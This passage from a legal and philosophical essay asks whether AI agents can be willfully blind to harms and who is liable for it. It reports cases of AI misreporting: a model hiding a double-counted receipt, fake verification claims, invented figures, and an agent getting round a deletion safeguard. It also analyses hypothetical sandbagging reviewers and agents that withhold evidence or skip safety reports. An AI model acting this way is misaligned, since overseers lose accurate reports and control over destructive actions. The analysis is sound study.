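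Ashok and colleagues conclude that auditors need access to models' parameters. Anthropic's work on Opus 5 suggests what an auditor might find with such access. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's activations into short plain-language descriptions. While auditing expenses in one task, the model noticed that one receipt would be counted twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap. The tool's descriptions included the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt hadn't mentioned a grader. The model reported the inflated total and left out the note.

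The visible reasoning alone shows that the model had noticed the double counting. The tool adds a possible reason for its silence. The same tool can also provide evidence against knowledge. In another task, a safeguard stopped the model from deleting rows of a database, and the model used a workaround to delete them without asking. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model believed the user had already approved the deletion, so it may not have knowingly disobeyed. No such approval appeared in the transcript.

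Anthropic took these examples largely from an early version of the model and from transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, so they don't show how common such cases are. The tool's descriptions are also a model's output and may be wrong.

### Claims of checks that never happened

An agent that falsely claims to have checked something has a record that it didn't run the check, and it conceals that fact. It doesn't have the result, and the false claim can keep it from getting one, because a user who thinks the check is finished has no reason to ask the agent to run it.

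*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collected several such cases from screenshots and chat transcripts that users had posted on X. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved some files to disk, but it had only kept their contents in its context. The user twice asked it to verify this, and it said the files were there. The contents were lost when the software later condensed the context to save space.

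In another case, an AI reported win rates and profits from tests of a trading strategy on the user's past data that it had never run. It later said it had made up the figures "to sound authoritative". Another agent sent alerts about supposedly popular posts, with invented view counts, without querying a database or opening a browser. When the user caught it, it promised to stop, but it continued. A coding agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then invented data to make the repair look successful. It said it did this "so you'd stop being angry".

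Of these, the case of the unsaved files is closest to deliberate avoidance. The user asked for a check, and the agent's answer ended the inquiry, which is a more overt act than leaving a file unopened. If the agent had suspected that the files were missing and answered to avoid finding out, it would have met the deliberate-avoidance requirement. But nothing in the incident shows that it suspected anything. It may have treated the text in its context as if it were already on the disk. CofounderGPT seems to have been hiding a failure rather than avoiding learning of one, at least by the time it invented the data.

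The agents' explanations are also weak evidence of motive. The explanations came after users confronted the agents, and Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" shows that a model can make up a reason for something it didn't choose to write. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some of the posts could be fake or exaggerated, and that ordinary malfunction is hard to distinguish from deliberate deception.

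### Withholding facts from a reviewer

An agent can keep itself from learning of a harm by withholding a fact from someone who will report back to it, as Pentalpha did with its lawyer. AI agents could do this routinely, because developers often have one agent, the orchestrator, divide up a job and hand parts of it to other agents.

Suppose the hospital agent is an orchestrator that needs a reviewing agent's approval before the release. The orchestrator has read the alarming test logs and thinks there is a 60% chance of a dangerous fault. The reviewer can run clinical tests, but knows only what the orchestrator sends. If there is a fault, the reviewer would find it 90% of the time with the logs, because it would know where to look, and 10% of the time without them. It never reports a fault that isn't there. These invented numbers illustrate what the orchestrator would give up by leaving out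 the logs.

| What the orchestrator sends | Chance that the reviewer reports a fault | Chance of a fault if the reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Release plan and test logs | 54% | 13% |
| Release plan only | 6% | 57% |

The reviewer approves when it misses a fault, which happens in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of cases, and when there is no fault, which happens in 40%. The last figure, the chance of a fault after an approval, is therefore 0.54 / 0.94, or about 57%.

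Leaving out the logs cuts the orchestrator's chance of learning about a fault from 54% to 6%. The reviewer's approval should then lower its suspicion only from 60% to 57%. It would be in much the same position as Musselman after she asked the manufacturer's consultant about her billing code. The orchestrator could use the approval as an excuse when it reported to the administrator, but it would have almost no new reason to think the assistant was safe.

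Omitting the logs is an outward step, but the orchestrator might have done it only to keep the message short. As with the two unopened reports, researchers could check whether it also omits equally long material about server costs.

They could also change who receives the reviewer's findings. If the orchestrator sends the logs when the findings will go only to the administrator, but withholds them when the findings will come back to itself, that would be good evidence that it is avoiding knowledge. If it withholds them only when the administrator will see the findings, it is more likely concealing the problem from the administrator. If it withholds them in both cases, it might just be trying to get the release to go ahead, regardless of who stays ignorant.

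The example counts as deliberate avoidance only because the orchestrator hasn't confirmed the fault. If it had already read the validation report and left the findings out of its message, the reviewer could tell it little that it didn't know. Its silence would again be concealment, even if its message were word for word the same.

### Investigating badly on purpose

Sandbagging can also prevent learning. A model that deliberately underperforms on an investigation may never find the answer, whereas on an exam it hides an answer it already has.

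Suppose the orchestrator passes on the logs this time and asks the reviewer to investigate. The reviewer suspects a fault and is able to run 200 patient records through the triage assistant, but it runs only 20 and truthfully reports that it found nothing wrong. If the fault affects 2% of records, the chance of finding it in n randomly chosen records is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance of finding the fault is about 33% with 20 records and 98% with 200. By running fewer records than it could, the reviewer has probably kept itself, the orchestrator and the administrator from learning of the fault. The reviewer suspected the fault, and if it ran so few records to avoid finding it, it would also meet the deliberate-avoidance requirement on the intention reading.

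To show that a reviewer underperformed to avoid learning of a fault, researchers would have to rule out other explanations. If the reviewer stops at 20 records even when the logs look reassuring, it may be unable to handle more or may just do too little work in general. If the orchestrator told it to run only 20, the reviewer was underperforming on instruction, and researchers would suspect the orchestrator of avoidance instead. A reviewer that usually runs 200 records but runs far fewer when the logs are alarming and a fault would stop the release would suggest deliberate avoidance.

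Anthropic tests how thoroughly its models investigate, but the tests can't reveal this pattern. In one evaluation, a model has to work out why a computing job is failing, and a careless investigation could lead it to take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion on every problem, but that conclusion was always to take no action, so a model could do well by being hesitant. Anthropic thinks this is why the older Opus 4.7 scored above the more capable Mythos 5. As described, the problems also gave the models no particular reason to prefer not to find the cause.

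A bad investigation can also show that the investigator already knew the answer. Suppose the reviewer ran 200 records but chose them itself and found no fault. If it had chosen them at random, the chance of missing the fault would have been under 2%. Like the patient who scores below chance, a reviewer that repeatedly missed faults this way would probably need to know which records revealed them in order to leave those records out. It would then be concealing the faults, whereas the reviewer that stopped at 20 records might not know about the fault.

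## Whose act the avoidance is: model, developer or operator

Suppose the hospital agent's behavior looks deliberate on every test so far. It leaves the safety report closed only when the logs are alarming and a fault would stop the release, and it opens the report as soon as a fault no longer matters. The avoidance could still be the act of the agent, the developer that trained it, the operator that put it to work (here, the hospital), or more than one of them. For example, if a manager tells a clerk not to open the mail and the clerk is glad not to, both may be avoiding what is in it.

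In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate the question of an AI system's legal status from that of how to attribute its conduct. They argue that courts could treat what an AI does as intentional for a particular legal purpose without making the AI a legal person. A court might therefore say that the agent avoided the report on purpose and still hold only the hospital liable.

### Judging only the people behind the model

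Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want courts to focus on the people and companies behind an AI program. Today's programs don't have intentions in the way humans do, they argue, so if liability depends on intention, using a program could protect everyone involved. They would treat the program as an agent acting for a human or corporate principal, and hold the principal to an objective standard based on what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the principal had in mind. Using a program in place of an employee would not reduce the care owed. The principal could be liable for what the program does on its behalf, for training or supervising it badly, or for hosting a program that creates foreseeable risks.

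Ayres and Balkin's best argument is that the law's reasons for considering people's states of mind don't apply to programs. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors in an online-threats case must show that the defendant understood he was putting people in fear. Without this rule, people might censor themselves to avoid prosecution. A program has no political liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the benefit of a subjective standard.

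But the administrator would be punished, not the program. If prosecutors could convict administrators of "knowingly" releasing a dangerous device because a reasonable person would have made the agent open the report, administrators would lose the protection that subjective standards provide. An objective standard is much easier to defend when the hospital owes compensation than when someone may go to prison.

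Ayres and Balkin also propose that the law should, where necessary, presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This presumption would be a mistake for willful blindness, because it would treat every skipped check as deliberate avoidance, whatever the reason. Their approach works better as a replacement for the doctrine. A court would decide whether the hospital took reasonable care to make its agent read safety reports, and nobody would have to explain why the agent didn't read them.

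### Functional tests of a model's guilt

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) are more willing to find fault in the software itself. They focus on what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine does what would be a crime for a person and no identifiable person is criminally to blame. Sarch also wrote the account that bases willful ignorance on a breached duty to inform oneself.

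Under a common theory, people are criminally culpable to the extent that their behavior shows too little regard for interests the law protects. Private feelings matter little on this theory, so a corporation can be culpable too. If a company learns that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and changes nothing, its decisions show too little regard for the town. An AI system able to take account of human interests and legal requirements could also be culpable if it acted as though they mattered little.

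They adapt Bratman's account of intention to define purpose. On this account, a system has the purpose of causing an outcome if it watches for ways to make that outcome more likely and adjusts its behavior accordingly. The hospital agent would have the purpose of staying ignorant if it kept finding ways around the report, for instance by closing a window that displayed it automatically. They suggest defining knowledge by a cluster of dispositions, such as affirming the fact when asked, acting as if it were true, and revising plans on learning that it is uncertain. Courts could hear experts on how such systems work but might not have to examine the agent's code.

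One of Abbott and Sarch's examples resembles an agent that avoids bad news to protect its score. A self-driving car has learned to reduce shadows on the street, because fewer shadows go with better driving scores, and it hits pedestrians to get rid of theirs. Abbott and Sarch suspect that the car hits them intentionally, as a means to its other goals, but leave the question open. The same reasoning would suggest that the agent stays ignorant intentionally, as a means to protecting its score.

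The weak point is the test for knowledge when it is adapted to suspicion. Asking the agent whether the assistant is safe may create the suspicion the question was meant to detect, so the agent's tendency to answer a certain way is little evidence by itself. The main evidence would have to be the agent's unprompted behavior, such as warning a nurse.

Meeting such tests would not settle whether anyone should punish the agent. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, includes direct liability among three models of how AI could be criminally liable. In a passage that Abbott and Sarch quote, he sees no reason to exempt an AI that meets every element of an offense. They take several objections more seriously:

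- An AI's guilt might always reduce to the guilt of people nearby. They reply that this would be true only if the law criminalized momentary lapses of attention and tiny bits of carelessness, and let investigators search companies for them.
- Punishing the software could harm an innocent owner who relies on it. They reply that punishing people also harms the innocent, such as a prisoner's children, and that reprogramming would do less damage than destruction.
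- Punishment is supposed to be unpleasant, and they assume that AI experiences nothing. One of their replies is that a court might convict an AI without punishing it.

They conclude that punishing AI is coherent but not justified. It would require radical legal changes, might confuse the public about what criminal law is for, and could lead toward rights for machines. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with broader civil liability. Their position allows that a model could deliberately avoid knowledge and still should not be punished.

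### Giving the model a duty to look

A breached duty seemed the easiest element of willful blindness to prove, but it was unclear whether a model can have duties. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law could give it some, because an entity that can reason about legal rules and change its behavior to fit them can have duties even if it has no rights and isn't a legal person. They concede that nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to do so.

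Critics say that many duties involve a state of mind, which software lacks. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that many of the mental states in law are plausibly functional. An intention, for example, may consist largely of a disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what frustrates it. Developers arguably try to train such dispositions into their models. O'Keefe and colleagues also think that courts can ask which way of attributing mental states best protects society, whatever the truth about the model's mind.

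One rule they suggest is that an AI "knows" whatever someone put into it while it was working. This would be simple to apply, since software can log the context. But the hospital agent would then count as knowing everything in the test logs but nothing in the unopened report, so leaving reports closed would become the easiest way to avoid legal knowledge. The rule therefore needs something like willful blindness alongside it. It would also treat the agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment as knowing of a danger that some of them may never have pieced together from two pages.

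A legislature could avoid most of this by giving agents a plain duty to read the available safety evidence before releasing a medical system. Nobody would then need to decide whether the agent suspected anything. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest something similar for other offenses: an AI would break a rule if it did the prohibited act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

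O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should have legal duties, because otherwise a company could replace an employee who has legal obligations with software that has none. Developers could then blame the agent for breaching its own duty, so they also want developers and users to be required to ensure that their agents follow the law.

### A disposition that someone else installed

A simple argument for blaming only the developer is that the hospital agent never chose to be a system that skips worrying reports. Training made it one, so the avoidance belongs to whoever trained it.

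Philosophers have tested this kind of reasoning on people. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom tells four versions of a story in which a man named Plum kills a woman named White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists directly control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment.
2. They programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. His family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
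4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine everything people do.

In every version, Plum acts on his own desires and can respond to reasons. Pereboom thinks Plum plainly isn't to blame when the neuroscientists control him, and finds nothing that changes from one case to the next that could make him blameworthy. He concludes that Plum isn't to blame in an ordinary deterministic world either.

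The trained agent resembles the Plum of the second and third cases. But anyone who uses Pereboom's argument to excuse it must also consider excusing people whose upbringing made them callous. Pereboom accepts that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, although he would still allow society to restrain dangerous people. Courts don't accept his view of blame. Michael McKenna argued in a 2008 reply that if the ordinary Plum can be responsible and no relevant difference separates the cases, the manipulated Plum may be responsible too.

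The argument also doesn't rule out that a model with an installed disposition could avoid a report deliberately, even if it isn't blameworthy. In Pereboom's example, Plum kills White intentionally even though neuroscientists programmed him, and Pereboom denies only that Plum deserves blame. The model's blamelessness would undermine the equal-culpability rationale for willful blindness, but the model could still meet the deliberate-avoidance requirement.

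Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) offers a possible reason to excuse the model but not the callous adult. Mele describes a philosopher, Ann, who works extremely hard because of values she has developed over her life. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but cares about other things, until their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Both now work equally hard for the same reasons, but only Ann seems to govern her own life, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to judge and control what she values.

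It is unclear whether fine-tuning does this to a model. Beth had settled values that the brainwashers overrode. A pretrained model can continue a text by a careful safety inspector or by a reckless one, and it doesn't clearly have commitments of its own for fine-tuning to bypass. It may be more like a child with no settled character, whose parents also shape its values without its informed consent. The comparison with Beth is stronger if a developer takes a finished model that reliably reads safety reports and trains it to stop.

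The difference might instead lie in whether the agent endorses its disposition. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people are not simply driven by their desires, because they can want to have some desires and not others. An addict who hates his craving relates to it differently from one who welcomes it. Researchers could describe the skipping habit to the hospital agent and ask whether it approves. But training also shapes what a model says about itself, so its approval might be another installed disposition. The same problem arises with Beth, who would sincerely endorse her new values after the brainwashing.

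The ability to revise a disposition seems more useful because researchers can observe it. A callous adult can meet the people he has hurt, feel ashamed and gradually change. Suppose researchers show the hospital agent cases in which patients were hurt because it skipped reports. If it then opens reports it would otherwise have skipped, even when skipping them still scores better, its own reasoning can at least change the disposition. If no case changes its behavior, the habit looks more like something the developer did to it.

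A model's revisions usually don't last, however. Its parameters stay fixed, so the next copy will skip reports again unless someone retrains it or the agent can leave a note that later copies will read. The developer has most of the power to change the habit permanently. That is a reason to hold the developer responsible for a habit it has noticed and left in place, whether or not the agent is also responsible.

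### The company's own mind

A hospital or a developer is usually a company, and companies have no minds in the ordinary sense. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, courts generally attribute to a company the mental states of employees acting within their jobs. Diamantis explains in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that automation disrupts this, because algorithms aren't employees and have no mental states that the law recognizes. When software makes the decisions behind misconduct, there may be no mental state to attribute to the company, which gives companies a reason to automate too early.

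Diamantis argues that searching for a guilty programmer usually won't help, because most harmful algorithms have no programmer who intended or knew of the harm. He also rejects what he calls science fictions, such as robot minds. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) instead proposes treating a company that uses an algorithm in an employee's role as having whatever mental state it would have had if employees had behaved the same way. The name comes from the philosophical idea that a mind can extend into the tools a person thinks with, such as a notebook. *Employed Algorithms* (2022) limits a related proposal to algorithms that a company substantially controls and substantially benefits from.

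Under the first proposal, a court would imagine a release manager doing what the hospital agent did. If a jury could infer from the manager's record that he left the report closed on purpose, it could attribute the same purpose to the hospital, whether or not the agent has a mind.

The same behavior can be stronger evidence of purpose in a person than in a model. If a release manager leaves one crucial report unread, jurors can reasonably wonder what he was afraid of, because careful managers usually read such reports. AI agents leave files unread more routinely, and in Smyth and colleagues' tests the more likely reason was the amount of work. Treating the two cases alike would sometimes attribute to a company a purpose that no person or model had. Diamantis could answer that the aim is to stop companies from gaining a legal advantage by automating, and that this justifies some inaccuracy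 about purpose.

*Operationalising Extended Cognition* offers a way to measure how easily a company could have known. Its score for a method of finding something out is:

score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + cost / reference cost)

A method of learning a fact can be scored on its error rate and the time it takes, and a company's score for that fact is the score of its best available method. Suppose a court uses one hour as the reference time, and the company could either open a validation report or retest the assistant, each with a 5% error rate. Opening the report takes ten seconds and scores about 0.95. If the report didn't exist and staff needed 16 hours to retest the assistant, retesting would score about 0.06. The paper suggests that deliberately suppressing an easy, reliable check could be evidence of a company's intent.

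A high score shows that the hospital could easily have found out about a fault, but not that anyone suspected one or avoided the check for that reason. It is therefore better evidence of what the hospital ought to have known than of willful blindness. A company could also lower its score by keeping poor records. To address this, the paper proposes a wider index of how many legally important facts a company is able to learn. A consistently low index would itself count against the company.

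### Tracing the avoidance back to training

A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he hits someone, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing, since it follows responsibility back to an earlier choice. A developer can be responsible for a model's avoidance in the same way, even if the model suspected nothing and had no purpose.

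A company might sell both the triage assistant and the agent that releases it. Complaints have convinced its managers that the assistant probably misses heart attacks, and they know that the validation reports would confirm it. They change the agent's reward so that opening those reports lowers its score, because they don't want the findings to reach anyone who would have to tell them. The managers seem to meet both requirements of *Global-Tech*, since they suspect a particular fact and have taken an outward step to avoid learning it. The agent is their means of doing so, as the uninformed lawyer was Pentalpha's.

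The criminal law doctrine of innocent agency covers people who act through others. For example, an adult who has a five-year-old deliver drugs is normally guilty in the child's place. Hallevy's model of perpetration through another applies this idea to AI. According to Abbott and Sarch, it could cover someone who programs a system to commit a crime, provided the system can sensibly count as an innocent agent.

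Most developers know much less about the facts. A company that trains a general-purpose agent may expect some future customer to have a dangerous product, but it won't know which one. If each of 100 releases has a 2% chance of a serious fault, there is an 87% chance that at least one is faulty, even though each release is probably fine. Kozinski's answer about FedEx's packages applies here. A developer that rewards skipping under these conditions may be reckless, but it doesn't believe that any particular fault is highly probable.

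Suppose a developer penalizes long tasks only to save computing time, and the agent learns to skip reports as a side effect. The developer suspected no fault and wasn't trying to prevent anyone from finding one. Its failure to notice may be negligent, but it isn't willful blindness. The history of the reward could help a court distinguish this developer from one that wanted ignorance. A developer that wanted only speed should be happy to exempt safety reports from the penalty once opening them takes almost no time, whereas one that wanted ignorance would resist the exemption.

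Tracing also becomes doubtful when nobody could have foreseen where the earlier choice would lead. In "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005), Manuel Vargas describes Jeff, who decides as a teenager to become a jerk because jerks seem popular. Decades later, he lays off his employees with needless cruelty. He seems blameworthy for that, but his teenage self could hardly have foreseen it. Vargas uses such cases to question whether tracing explains as much of our responsibility as philosophers assume.

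Developers have less excuse than Jeff because they can test a model before releasing it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that a developer shouldn't escape liability just because the route to a harm was novel, complex or obscure. On this view, a developer might have to guard against agents that skip safety checks even if it couldn't predict which reward would cause this. Failing to do so might be negligent, but it wouldn't make an unforeseen side effect deliberate.

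A developer's position can change as it learns more. Suppose its engineers see the agent opening fewer reports during training and strongly suspect that it has learned to skip the alarming ones. If they cancel the test that would confirm this, they may be willfully blind to the agent's habit, although they still know nothing about the hospital's triage assistant.

The operator can take similar steps much more easily. A hospital administrator who has heard that the assistant is dangerous could remove the agent's permission to open the validation folder, or tell it to report only whether the release succeeded. The administrator would then be avoiding the finding, and the agent would have no meaningful choice. If the administrator had heard nothing and used the agent's default settings, the suspicion would have to come from someone else in the hospital.

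### When one part suspects and another doesn't look

Companies increasingly run several agents on one job. One of the hospital's agents might read the test logs and suspect a fault, while another releases the assistant without opening the report. Neither is willfully blind by itself, because no single agent both suspected the fault and made the decision. A court could find willful blindness only by combining the two agents.

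*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) is the best-known American precedent for combining employees' knowledge. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash at once by presenting several checks, each for less than that amount. The bank didn't report these withdrawals, although federal law required it to report cash transactions above $10,000. The trial judge told jurors that if different employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among employees and shouldn't escape liability just because no single employee understood the whole.

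Critics doubt that the decision supports such a broad rule. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, in "The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge" (1997), argued that courts and commentators had read too much into the cases cited for it. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government prove a contractor's guilty knowledge under the False Claims Act by adding up what various employees knew, because it thought this would punish companies for a loose kind of knowledge that the statute didn't cover. Even in *Bank of New England*, combining employees' knowledge wasn't enough for a conviction, because the jury also had to find that the bank had acted willfully.

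Willful blindness is especially hard to establish by combining what separate agents know. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault before anyone sees the evidence. One agent reads worrying test logs and another reads worrying complaints from nurses. Each kind of evidence is six times as likely if there is a fault as if there isn't, and the two are otherwise independent. Either one alone raises the chance of a fault to 40%, and both together raise it to 80%. The hospital's system therefore holds enough evidence for a strong suspicion, but no agent has seen both pieces. *Global-Tech* requires an actual belief in a high probability, and nothing in the system has formed that belief.

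Combining one agent's suspicion with another's failure to look also can't establish a purpose of avoiding knowledge. If the releasing agent skips the report to save time, that isn't avoidance, even if another agent suspects a harm, because the suspicion has to be part of the reason for not looking.

Abbott and Sarch describe a narrower version of the doctrine that avoids these problems. Under this version, an organization that culpably interferes with its internal flow of information counts as knowing what it kept itself from learning. If an engineer adds a filter that deletes safety warnings from the messages between agents, the hospital could count as knowing what the filter removed. If the warnings disappear because a length limit cuts them along with other content, nobody has clearly avoided anything. An agent might also learn in training not to pass on warnings, which again raises the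 question of whether the act was the agent's or its developer's.

Two copies of one model doing both jobs would still be separate knowers. They have the same parameters and therefore the same dispositions, but only one of them has read the logs that raise the suspicion. Even a single agent can fail to know on one turn what it worked out on an earlier one if, as in Zhou and colleagues' setup, its reasoning doesn't carry over. The designers of such a system have much the same responsibility as a bank that decides what its tellers tell each other.

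### What courts and statutes provide so far

No court appears to have held that an AI system had a guilty mind of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that imposing legal duties directly on AI agents would be a significant change. They compare their rule about what an AI knows with an existing rule that treats a company as having notice of what is in its own records. Where the existing rule applies, the hospital might have notice of the validation report even though nobody opened it. But many criminal statutes require actual knowledge rather than notice.

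Courts can give legal effect to what software does without treating it as having a mind. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. When a state of mind matters, a court may look to the programmer's. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. One party argued that the other had known the price was a mistake. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer knew and believed, from when he wrote the software until it made the trades. They relied on the fact that the software followed fixed instructions, so their approach may not suit a model whose developer can't predict what it will do.

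In California, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI it developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on October 13, 2025, and is reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Under it, neither the hospital nor the agent's developer could defend itself by saying that the agent had decided not to look.

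The statute still lets a defendant raise other defenses and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen the skipped reports, or that the hospital was to blame for not checking its agent's work. According to the California Legislature's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defenses and evidence.

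The California rule covers civil lawsuits and doesn't attribute a mental state to anyone. If a claim requires knowledge, the plaintiff must still show that a person or company knew, and the agent's avoidance doesn't automatically count as theirs. This may hardly matter in an ordinary negligence case, where the plaintiff only has to show that the hospital or the developer was careless in letting an agent release a medical system without reading the report.
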